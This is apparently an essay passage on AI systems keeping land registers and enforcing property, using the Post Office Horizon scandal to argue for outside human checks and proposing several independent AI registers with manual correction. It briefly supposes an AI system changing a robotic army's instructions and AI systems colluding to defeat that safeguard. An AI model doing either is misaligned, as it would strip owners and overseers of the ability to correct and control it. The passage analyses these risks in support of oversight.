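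Computers already keep nearly all these ledgers. An economy run by AI systems would differ if nobody outside the system could check an entry and overrule it. The case of Horizon, an accounting system the British Post Office used from 1999, shows how much those outsiders matter. Horizon reported false shortfalls in the tills of local branches. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches pay, often from their savings, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A group of the victims won in the High Court in 2019, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions. Horizon was ordinary software with no aims of its own. The victims got redress after two decades because journalists, judges and legislators did not depend on Horizon.

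Automated enforcement could also make property safer. A police robot that always followed the register could not be bribed and would not take the woman's house for itself. Hume thought rulers depend on opinion because they need soldiers who agree to obey, and robots would remove that need. Trammell and Patel warn that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support. The same army would protect every owner until a person or an AI system changed its instructions.

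Relying on a single AI system would also concentrate the risk in rare but total failures. If 1,000 registrars each keep a thousandth of the land register, and each has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting that part in any year, about ten will do so each year and the other 990 can help to repair the damage. A single AI system that keeps the whole register and has the same 1 per cent chance causes the same average loss. But it takes about a century on average to fail, and then every title fails at once, including those of the neighbours who might have helped the woman.

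Governments could keep some of the old protection by having several systems, built by different companies, each hold a copy of the register, and by letting people correct it by hand. A false entry would require agreement among most of the systems. Like Assadi's argument, this safeguard depends on AI systems finding it hard to act together. It would be much weaker if all the companies had built their systems on the same underlying model.
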